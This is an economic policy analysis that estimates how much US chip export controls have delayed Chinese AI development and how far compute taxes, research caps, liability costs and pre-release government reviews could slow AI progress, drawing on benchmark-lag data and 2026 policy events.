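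Chip counts make China look much stronger than it is. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 4.6 million AI chips in China by the end of 2025 against 14.3 million in the United States, excluding smuggled and rented chips. But up to 1.9 million of the Chinese chips were weakened Nvidia models such as the H20, with the processing power of only about 300,000 H100s. The projection included another 1.9 million from Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, but Epoch AI cites reports that Huawei made 200,000 in 2024, and McGuire cites estimates of 200,000 to 400,000 for 2025.

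Huawei's main problem is getting enough high-bandwidth memory. In 2025 the shortage may have left it with processors for far more chips than it could finish. The research firm SemiAnalysis optimistically estimates that SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, could produce tens of millions of processors a year if it made nothing else on its best production lines. Even so, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Feith, in an analysis for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate of 1 to 2 percent of total US production.

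### How much would China have had without the controls?

Before the controls, China accounted for 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire. If China had obtained the same share of the world's AI compute since then, it would now have 4 to 5 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.8 million. On that assumption, the controls have reduced China's compute by 30 to 44 percent.

The assumption may be too generous to China. Much of the growth in chip sales after 2022 came from large American cloud companies, which invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. If compute were proportional to spending, China would have about an eighth of the total, slightly less than it seems to have now. McGuire replies that Chinese companies spend little mainly because they cannot buy the chips. That is probably part of the reason, but American cloud companies also have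 more revenue to invest.

The total also does not show how scattered China's chips are. Training a large model is easiest with all the chips in one place, but smuggled or rented chips are often spread over many sites. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. It also estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 60 percent of ChinaTalk's total for all of China.

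### How far behind are Chinese models?

The commonly quoted seven-month lag between Chinese and American models is the average since 2023 on Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. The lag has ranged from four to 14 months over that period. The data end in December 2025.

Chinese models' lag behind the best American ones shrinks when a Chinese developer releases a strong model and grows until the next one. In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3 matched a score that the best American models had reached three to four months earlier. The models that Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek released between September and December scored about the same as Qwen3, so the lag had grown to around eight months by the end of the year. Measuring the lag just after a major Chinese release therefore gives an unusually low figure.

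Two newer sets of estimates use similar statistical methods. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, compares Chinese and American models on benchmarks it chooses in advance, some of them secret. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), by an independent analyst, gives a preliminary score for Moonshot's Kimi K3 on Epoch's index. It also measures the model's lag on the Artificial Analysis Index, which gives more weight to coding and agent tasks.

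| Chinese model, 2026 | Basis of comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | CAISI's benchmarks | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks | 2 months |
| GLM-5.2, June | CAISI's benchmarks | 6 months |
| Kimi K3, July | Epoch's index | 4 to 5 months |
| Kimi K3, July | Artificial Analysis Index | 1 to 2 months |

CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro did worst on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including one that CAISI had kept secret. Developers may tune their models for well-known benchmarks, so the longer lag estimates are more believable. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. An indirect Epoch AI measure from May puts the lag since January 2026 lower, at four months, but it compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, rather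 than Chinese models with American ones.

Press coverage of Kimi K3 went further. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) wrote that the model had "all but erased" the American lead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that benchmark scores differed by 6 percent in June, but a difference of that size could represent two weeks of progress or a year. The gap also varies by field. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in which Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and the best American models completed 28.5.

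All of these figures measure how long ago American models first performed as well as a Chinese model does now. The time China will take to match the best current American model may be different. scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, would take almost nine months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to a limited group in April 2026. The projection extends short and uneven trends, so it could be off by several months.

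The credible estimates put Chinese developers four to eight months behind American ones in mid-2026. No estimate yet includes the models that American developers released that autumn. A six-month lag is also a larger gap in capability than it used to be, because time horizons are growing faster. When the time horizon doubled every seven months, a developer six months behind had a horizon a little over half as long as the leader's. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, it would be less than a third as long.

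### Why the lag is not the effect of the controls

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, and Epoch's series begins after they took effect, so it has no earlier lag to compare with. Chinese developers might have trailed American ones anyway because they had less money. Researchers disagree about whether talent also contributed to the lag. McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in researchers and algorithms, whereas scaling01 counts talent among the American advantages. If money or talent explains part of the lag, the controls explain less of it.

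Other factors shorten China's lag and so hide some of the controls' effect. Both countries' researchers publish many of their methods, and a follower can see which approaches have worked without repeating the failed experiments. Chinese developers also use distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, which lets them benefit from experiments run on American chips. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reports that the growing use of distillation could undercut the chip controls.

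Nobody knows how much distillation helps. Anthropic has traced several large distillation attempts to Chinese developers, and scaling01 found that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis Index since about August to October 2025. More distillation could explain this, but so could developers tuning their models for the index. The best evidence that distillation matters is the delay of GLM-5.5, Z.AI's next large model, which it had planned to release in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes an unnamed source who blames the delay partly on better American safeguards against distillation.

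If distillation lets Chinese developers stay only a few months behind American releases, the lag could stay the same even while chip controls greatly weaken their ability to advance on their own. The damage would then show only once American companies blocked distillation.

### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

Chinese developers have produced some remarkably efficient models, which could be induced innovation. In Epoch's data, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, but used an estimated one-eighth of the training compute. Three months of algorithmic progress at the usual pace would reduce the compute required by only about a quarter. CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks.

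Scarcity may not be the cause of Chinese models' efficiency. Distillation also reduces the compute a developer needs, and estimates of training compute leave out failed experiments. American developers make efficient models too when they want a cheap product. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which used only about a fifth more training compute than R1 and scored within about two points of it. Prices are also a poor measure of efficiency, because a company can sell below cost to attract users. At least one Chinese model, Kimi K3, is not lean. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and scaling01 judges that it needs more computation than American models to reason through a problem.

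Chinese developers themselves say that access to chips limits them. According to McGuire, DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in the technical paper on its V3.2 model in December 2025. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that it expects to take a year or longer between releases if it loses all access to foreign data centres. Such statements can be self-serving, because a shortage is a convenient excuse for a late model, but developers seem to have little reason to make one up in a technical paper.

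The earlier estimates of how progress depends on compute also make Moonshot's forecast plausible. In the proportional model, a developer that permanently lost 37 to 55 percent of its compute would eventually fall six months further behind. A company that rents many of its chips abroad could lose that much. But if every later release also took twice as long, Moonshot would fall another six months behind with each one. For that to happen, its compute would also have to grow more slowly.

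A shortage of chips can make developers more efficient and still slow them down. Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters, in November 2026 and says its design lets it match models about three to four times as large. With more chips, Z.AI could presumably have used the same design to build a better model. Chinese developers also publish many of their methods, so American companies with far more compute can use them too.

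### Have the controls worked?

Supporters of the controls point mainly to hardware. The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and McGuire expects them to be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Controls on chipmaking machines have left SMIC with a production process that Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020. The chips Huawei planned for 2026 were less powerful than the best one it was already selling. On this evidence, the controls have clearly held back China's chip industry, and the gap with American chips is growing.

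It is much less clear that the controls have held back China's AI models. The models' lag in 2026 is about the same as the average since 2023, and possibly shorter, although the controls should by now have had time to work. China replaced a large part of the chips it could not legally import by smuggling and renting chips. The controls also push customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia towards Huawei, just as earlier controls on other goods encouraged Chinese suppliers to invent replacements, but Huawei has so far been unable to make enough chips for these customers.

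CSIS argues more specifically that China's national chip total matters less than whether it can gather enough chips for one leading developer. It thought China could already match training runs on 100,000 chips, and perhaps several hundred thousand, but would be unable to keep up by 2030, when a single model might require millions. China may fall short sooner than that. To match the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025, one Chinese company would have needed 60 percent of the country's entire supply, including rented chips.

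Both sides can therefore be right about different periods. When leading models needed tens of thousands of chips, China could get enough. As that number rises and the United States closes the remaining loopholes, the controls should have a larger effect. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes Chinese developers losing access to both foreign compute and American models in the same month.

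### How long is the delay so far?

The table shows the delays that the proportional model gives for different estimates of the compute China has lost. The shorter delays are based on compute growing fivefold a year, and the longer ones on 2.5-fold growth.

| H100-equivalents without controls | With controls | Compute lost | Eventual delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million | 2.8 million | None | None |
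| 4 million | 2.8 million | 30 percent | 3 to 5 months |
| 5 million | 2.8 million | 44 percent | 4 to 8 months |
| 5 million | 1.8 million | 64 percent | 8 to 13 months |

The first row is unlikely, because without the controls China would have paid less for its compute and had better chips in larger clusters, even if it had bought no more compute. The last row, a delay of 13 months, is hard to reconcile with a lag of only four to eight months, because it implies that China would have been well ahead of the United States without the controls, despite spending far less. The delay so far is also shorter than the eventual one, since much of the loss is recent.

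A defensible estimate is that chip controls have delayed Chinese AI by one to eight months, most likely three to five. This does not cover any effect on the world's leading AI systems. If Chinese companies now lost all their rented compute, the delay would eventually grow by another three to five months, according to the model. Losing access to distillation could add more, but there is no good basis for estimating how much.

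Better figures on rented chips would narrow the range most, and licence applications under the November rule should give US officials some of those figures. The rule also creates a natural comparison between developers that rent heavily abroad, such as Moonshot, and those that rely on chips inside China. If the first group falls behind the second during 2027, the gap will be the first direct estimate of how far losing compute sets a developer back. Researchers would need to know how much each company depended on distillation, because American safeguards against it tightened at the same time, and to test every model on the same secret benchmarks.

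## How much could taxes, caps, licensing or liability slow AI?

Chip controls slow one country's AI development by cutting off part of its supply of compute. Governments could also slow AI development at home, or in many countries by agreement, if they taxed or capped compute, reviewed models before release or made developers liable for harm. Nobody has measured what a tax or cap on research compute would do, so any estimate has to combine evidence from other industries with assumptions about AI.

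The calculation follows the same steps for every policy. The policy changes the price or quantity of compute, which changes how much research developers do, and the lost research translates into months of delay. If developers permanently have only a fraction f of the compute they would otherwise have had, the delay formula for level effects becomes

delay = log₂(1/f) × doubling time of compute

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that world computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, which is a doubling time of about nine months. The training compute of leading language models has doubled about every five months. The doubling time for research compute is probably between these two, so the ranges below use both.

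### A 50 percent tax on compute

Suppose many governments jointly tax compute at 50 percent, and the price developers pay rises by the full amount. With a demand elasticity of 1, developers spend the same amount of money but get two-thirds as much compute as before. They lose 0.58 of a doubling, which delays them by about five months if compute doubles every nine months.

| Elasticity of demand for compute | Fall in compute | Delay, five-month doubling | Delay, nine-month doubling |
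|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 22 percent | 1.8 months | 3.2 months |
| 1 | 33 percent | 2.9 months | 5.3 months |
| 1.6 | 48 percent | 4.7 months | 8.4 months |
| 2 | 56 percent | 5.8 months | 10.5 months |

These are level effects, so the delays do not keep growing.

The elasticity of demand is unknown, but it depends on how easily researchers can replace compute. For a developer with a fixed research budget,

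elasticity of demand = s + (1 − s) × elasticity of substitution

where s is the share of the budget that goes on compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on serving customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else, so research compute made up about 59 percent of spending other than on serving customers. With s at 0.6, the two estimates of the elasticity of substitution by Whitfill and Wu, roughly zero and 2.58, give demand elasticities of 0.6 and 1.6.

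A developer's budget may also change when its costs rise. A developer with ample cash might spend more to protect its research, which would make the elasticity smaller. One that depends on investors could lose some of its funding, and its elasticity could then reach 2.

A tax on hardware alone would slow AI less than a tax on all compute. Servers make up 60 percent of the cost of owning a large AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, so a 50 percent tax on servers would raise the cost of compute by about 30 percent. At an elasticity of 1, the delay would be two to three and a half months.

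### Who pays the tax when chips are scarce?

This section has so far assumed that buyers pay the whole tax. Pass-through, the share of a tax that reaches the buyer's price, depends on how easily sellers can change the amount they produce. If chipmakers can make only a fixed number of chips and would make them even at a much lower price, a worldwide tax cannot change how many chips developers get. The price buyers pay also stays the same, because it depends on what they will pay for that number of chips. A chip that sold for $30,000 before the tax still costs the buyer $30,000, but the seller keeps $20,000 and the government takes $10,000.

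The table shows the cases in between, assuming a demand elasticity of 1 and a nine-month doubling time. The elasticity of supply is the percentage by which production rises when the seller's price rises by 1 percent.

| Elasticity of chip supply | Rise in buyers' price | Fall in compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | None |
| 0.5 | 14 percent | 13 percent | 1.8 months |
| 2 | 31 percent | 24 percent | 3.5 months |
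| Unlimited | 50 percent | 33 percent | 5.3 months |

In the short run, the chip market is probably close to the first row. Epoch AI found that advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip production in 2025. Manufacturers need years to add capacity for either, so a tax introduced during such a shortage would mostly reduce the profits of chip designers and memory makers.

But those profits pay for new factories and better chips, so the tax would slow the growth of supply, and the delay would build up over several years. A very high tax could also reduce supply immediately, if it left the seller with less per chip than it costs to make another.

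A subsidy covering a third of the cost of compute would give developers 50 percent more of it, assuming full pass-through and an elasticity of 1. That would bring progress forward by three to five months, as much as the tax would delay it. While factories are at full capacity, though, chip sellers would raise their prices and keep the subsidy, because output can't increase until new production lines open. A very high tax, by contrast, can reduce output quickly.

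### A cap on the growth of compute

Instead of raising the price, governments could limit how fast developers' compute grows. If a cap made compute double every 18 months instead of every nine, the time horizon of AI models would eventually grow half as fast in the proportional model by Whitfill and colleagues. Training runs would grow more slowly right away, while algorithmic progress would slow gradually because it depends on all the experiments developers have done so far.

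With the model's usual values, the cap delays AI by about 4 months after one year, 9 to 10 months after two and 14 to 16 months after three. Because the cap lowers the growth rate, the delay then lengthens by about six months for each further year the cap lasts. With a nine-month doubling time, this delay exceeds the one from a fully passed-through tax after about 15 months.

The estimate depends heavily on the proportional model, which did not predict the 2026 acceleration. If algorithms can improve quickly without much more compute, a cap on compute would slow progress by less than half.

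### A fall in investment

Investors could slow AI without any change in policy. If they cut funding so that AI companies permanently spent 30 percent less on compute than they otherwise would, and chip prices stayed the same, the delay would eventually be about three to five months. It would be shorter at first because companies would still have their existing chips. If total capacity would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, buying 30 percent fewer new chips would leave it 18 percent lower after one year and 25 percent lower after two.

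But if chip supply is fixed, the fall in demand would mainly lower chip prices. Developers would spend less and get nearly as much compute, until chipmakers cancelled their expansion plans. The low end of the range is therefore close to zero, as it is for the tax.

A 30 percent fall is not extreme by the standards of this industry. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies quadrupled between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and early 2026, so such a fall would return it to its level of less than a year earlier. A government could try to reduce investment by taxing it or restricting borrowing for it, but would have little control over the result because changes in investors' mood can easily outweigh a moderate tax. A short slump followed by a recovery would cause only a small lasting delay.

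### Liability costs of 10 percent of revenue

Suppose that damages, legal fees and insurance take a tenth of AI developers' revenue. If AI research responds to market size as drug research does, it would fall by about 2 percent with an elasticity of 0.23 and by 10 percent with an elasticity of 1, a delay of between one and six weeks.

Anthropic's 2025 figures help show whether this is plausible. Its revenue was about $4.5 billion, and a tenth of that is $450 million. This equals a quarter of the $1.8 billion left after paying for the compute that served customers, and 11 percent of its spending on research compute. If the company had taken the whole sum from research compute, the effect would have been close to that of an elasticity of 1.

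A steady cost of this kind is mild because developers can plan for it. A court order that unexpectedly takes a leading model off the market would be more disruptive, though a rival would probably take over many of that model's customers.

### A 30-day review before release

An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up an officially voluntary review of the most capable AI models in the United States. The government can examine a new model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with trusted partners; an earlier draft allowed 90 days. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* notes that the general public usually gets a model only after those partners, so the total delay can exceed 30 days.

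A review of this kind delays products by a month or more but hardly affects research if the developer can keep using the model internally. The developer's revenue arrives up to a month late, so even if each day of delay in revenue delayed research by a day, research would fall behind by at most a month.

The delays would add up if developers also had to wait before using a model in their own research. With a one-month wait, a developer that finishes a new model every three months and uses each to build the next would need four months per model, and its progress would slow by a quarter for as long as the rule lasted. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed such a rule. Gan explains that in the group's example, developers could do research only with models at least nine months old.

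### The interventions of June 2026

The US government soon went further than the order required. Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. On 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to general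 use the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 26 June it gave the model to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the government's approval for a broad launch on 8 July, and Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reported the launch the next day, a delay of 13 days for the public. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default.

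Both delays are shorter than 30 days and concern products, so they are almost no evidence of how such measures affect research. With the time horizon doubling every 3.6 months, even a complete 19-day halt in research would leave the next model's horizon only about 11 percent shorter, too little to distinguish from the usual variation between models. A longer ban could have harmed research more if it had also kept a developer's foreign researchers from using the company's own models.

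The risk analysis company RANE (2026) warned that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers win. A delay of two or three weeks is short compared with the Chinese lag of four to eight months, so the direct effect on the race was small. Unpredictable rules may matter more, because a developer cannot plan for a 30-day review if the government can extend it without warning. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the voluntary order effectively required developers to get approval, and Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later agreed. The government completed its review framework in August but did not publish it, and in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

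### The estimates together

The table assumes that each policy applies to all leading developers at once.

| Policy or event | Effect on compute or research | Delay | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent tax on compute | 0 to 56 percent less compute | 0 to 10 months, most likely 2 to 5 after several years | Standard tax theory, with rough estimates of demand and none of chip supply |
| Cap that halves the growth of compute | Half the growth rate | About 4 months after one year, 14 to 16 after three, and still growing | The proportional model, fitted to 2019 to 2025 |
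| 30 percent less AI investment | 0 to 30 percent less compute | 0 to 5 months | The same supply question as for the tax |
| Liability costs of 10 percent of revenue | 2 to 10 percent less research | 1 to 6 weeks | Elasticities from the drug industry |
| 30-day review before release | Little or no change | 1 month or more for products, 0 to 1 month for research | Two delayed releases in 2026 |
| Subsidy of a third of compute costs | 0 to 50 percent more compute | 0 to 5 months sooner | The tax calculation in reverse, at an elasticity of 1 |

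The tax range is wide mainly because it covers both a market where chipmakers cannot expand and one where they can expand freely. None of the ranges is a statistical margin of error.

### If only one country acts

Critics argue that a national compute tax would mostly move AI abroad. In *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, ITIF names Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates as likely places for new data centres and expects little effect on the global pace of AI.

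To see how large the shift could be, suppose that chip supply is fixed, data centres in the United States buy three-quarters of it, and the demand elasticity is 1 everywhere. If only the United States imposes a 50 percent tax on chips, the pre-tax price falls by a quarter. American data centres then pay 12.5 percent more, including the tax, and get 11 percent less compute, which sets them back by about a month and a half at a nine-month doubling time. Foreign data centres pay 25 percent less and get 33 percent more compute. The world's total compute does not change.

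American companies would still own many of the chips abroad and could use them for the same research, in which case the tax would barely slow even American developers. Taxing these companies on their compute worldwide would prevent this, but foreign competitors would still get cheaper chips.

Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the local measures on the ballot on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 such measures in 10 states. They restrict construction in various ways, and nobody has yet estimated how much capacity they will prevent or delay. If a tenth of all new capacity arrived a year late because developers had to find other sites, AI progress would fall behind by less than a month. If developers never built that tenth, the delay would be about six weeks. Developers still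 have plenty of other sites, so the effect would be large only if opposition spread or reached the few places with enough spare electricity.

Foreign competition also limits what a country can achieve by stopping all its own research. In a model by Gan, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted. It takes longer than six months because the follower initially gets 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. The world's best AI would therefore not improve for a year, and would then advance at the follower's own pace. Gan fitted the model to the AI Futures Project's judgement that catching up would take 12 months, so the figure is not independent evidence.

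### When a limit ends

Progress could jump when a government lifts a limit on AI, because chips improve and accumulate while the limit is in place. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for such jumps in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War and did not fully resume until 1963, when drivers first used jet engines developed for aircraft. Records then rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the old trend.

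This is weak evidence against a jump in AI, because few technologies have had a long pause imposed from outside. AI Impacts also gives three reasons why jumps might be rare: governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and researchers leave for other fields, and makers of an input stop improving it when they lose their main customer. The last reason applies much more to a ban on all AI development than to a cap on research. Under a research cap, developers could keep buying chips to serve customers, then use those chips for research when the cap ended.

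A temporary limit on compute has a lasting effect only if it reduces the supply of chips. For example, a cap might halve the growth of research compute for two years and delay AI by nine months. If developers had kept buying chips at the old rate and could move them all back to research when the cap ended, the delay would shrink to about three months once they had trained new models, and to one month a year later. If the cap instead covered chip purchases and nobody produced the missing chips, compute would stay a year behind its old path, and the delay would grow to 12 months after the cap ended.

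### Moving compute from customers to research

A developer that loses compute can protect its research by serving fewer customers. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool". Moving compute from customers to research could offset a small cut but not a large one.

In 2025 about 60 percent of Anthropic's spending on compute went to research and 40 percent to serving customers. If a tax had cut its total compute by a third, it could have kept research compute at the old level only by serving 84 percent fewer customers. If it had served half as many customers, research compute would have fallen by 22 percent, compared with 33 percent if it had cut both uses equally, and the delay would have been about three months instead of five. But half of its revenue would have been at risk, and investors would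 have had to replace that money.

Developers may now have even less compute to shift away from serving customers. Gan cites the 2026 accounts of one leading developer, which show that at least 73 percent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. If that company lost a third of its compute, it would have to cut those other uses even if it stopped serving customers altogether.

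### When AI does the research

The estimates change little if AI does most of the research, as long as compute keeps growing fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) uses the same 18-month model of AI-run research as Gan's other papers. By the model's formula, losing a third of research compute extends the period by 2.3 months. Compute in this model doubles every six months, so the simple delay formula gives 3.5 months for the same cut.

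The cut slows AI more if compute is growing slowly. With a fixed stock of chips and AI doing all the research, losing a third of the chips makes every later milestone take 1.5 times as long. If a cap stopped compute from growing, any further cut would therefore slow AI much more.

Because progress is faster now, a delay of a given length also holds back more capability than it would have done in 2025.

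### For and against compute taxes

Supporters of a compute tax want to slow automation so that workers and governments have time to adjust. Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics, has called the tax a "sensible policy lever" for this purpose. Albrecht (2026) quotes him but argues against the tax in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*.

Albrecht relies on a classic result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which says that governments should tax what people consume rather than the inputs firms use, because taxing inputs makes production less efficient. Compute is an input to drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so a tax on it raises costs in all of them. ITIF adds that the United States needs AI to speed up productivity growth, which forecasters expect to be only 1.4 percent a year until 2035.

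The result assumes that the input causes no harm to others. If rapid AI development creates risks that developers do not bear, a tax could make them take those risks into account. Albrecht accepts this principle but argues that compute may benefit others instead, for instance because companies learn from each other's experience. That would justify a subsidy, though he doubts that anyone knows how to design one. Choosing between a tax and a subsidy therefore requires judging whether the risks to others outweigh the benefits, which the elasticities cannot show.

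The objections also depend on whether chipmakers pass the tax on to buyers. If chipmakers absorb it, the tax does not raise the cost of drug discovery or slow automation, and the government collects money from their unusually high profits at little cost to anyone else. If buyers pay, the tax slows AI, as supporters want, but also causes the harms critics describe. A compute tax therefore cannot slow AI much while raising revenue at little cost to buyers. Critics add that it would raise too little money to matter much. The economist Anton Korinek, whom Albrecht quotes, expects it to bring in only "a little bit of money".

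Deciding what to tax is a practical problem. If AI compute were defined narrowly, companies could relabel their chips to avoid the tax, but a broad definition would also cover video games and ordinary cloud services. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish between taxing the stock of chips and data centres and taxing the flow of AI services that people buy. They are more sympathetic to taxing services, with an exemption for sales to businesses. Such a tax would be easier to define, but it would slow research only by reducing developers' revenue. At 10 percent, it would probably slow it no more than liability costs of the same size.

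### For and against research caps

A cap on research compute leaves developers free to serve customers, so it avoids raising the price of AI for hospitals and banks. It also limits the amount of compute directly, whereas the effect of a tax depends on unknown elasticities. However, nobody knows in advance how much the cap will cost. If a valuable discovery required more compute than the cap allowed, a developer could not pay extra to pursue it.

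A compute cap would have to cover experiments as well as final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training runs of the models it released. Limiting those runs alone would leave the other 90 percent free for finding better algorithms. A limit on single runs is easier to check, though, so it could back up a broader cap.

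Inspectors would also have to tell research from other work. Cloud providers can see whether chips are training a model or running one, but they would find it much harder to tell safety research from research that makes models more capable, and some work does both. Developers would have a strong reason to relabel their work so that they report less research. When China instead rewarded firms for reporting more research, about 30 percent of the reported increase was relabelled spending.

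Even a strict cap causes only a limited delay while compute is growing. In an example from the AI Futures Project, developers must use at least 70 percent of their compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. That leaves 5 percent for making models more capable, a tenth of the share Gan assumes at full speed. By Gan's formula, this extends the 18-month period to about 33 months. The rule that would be best for three competing developers together cuts capability research to about 0.06 percent of their compute and extends the period to 69 months. That result assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, so it illustrates how much slowing might be worthwhile under extreme risk. The formula for the dates does not depend on that assumption.

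A developer is unlikely to accept such limits alone. In Gan's model, when one developer slows down, its rivals slow down less than it does, because each still gains from finishing first. In September 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence that commits them to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and doesn't limit the pace of development.
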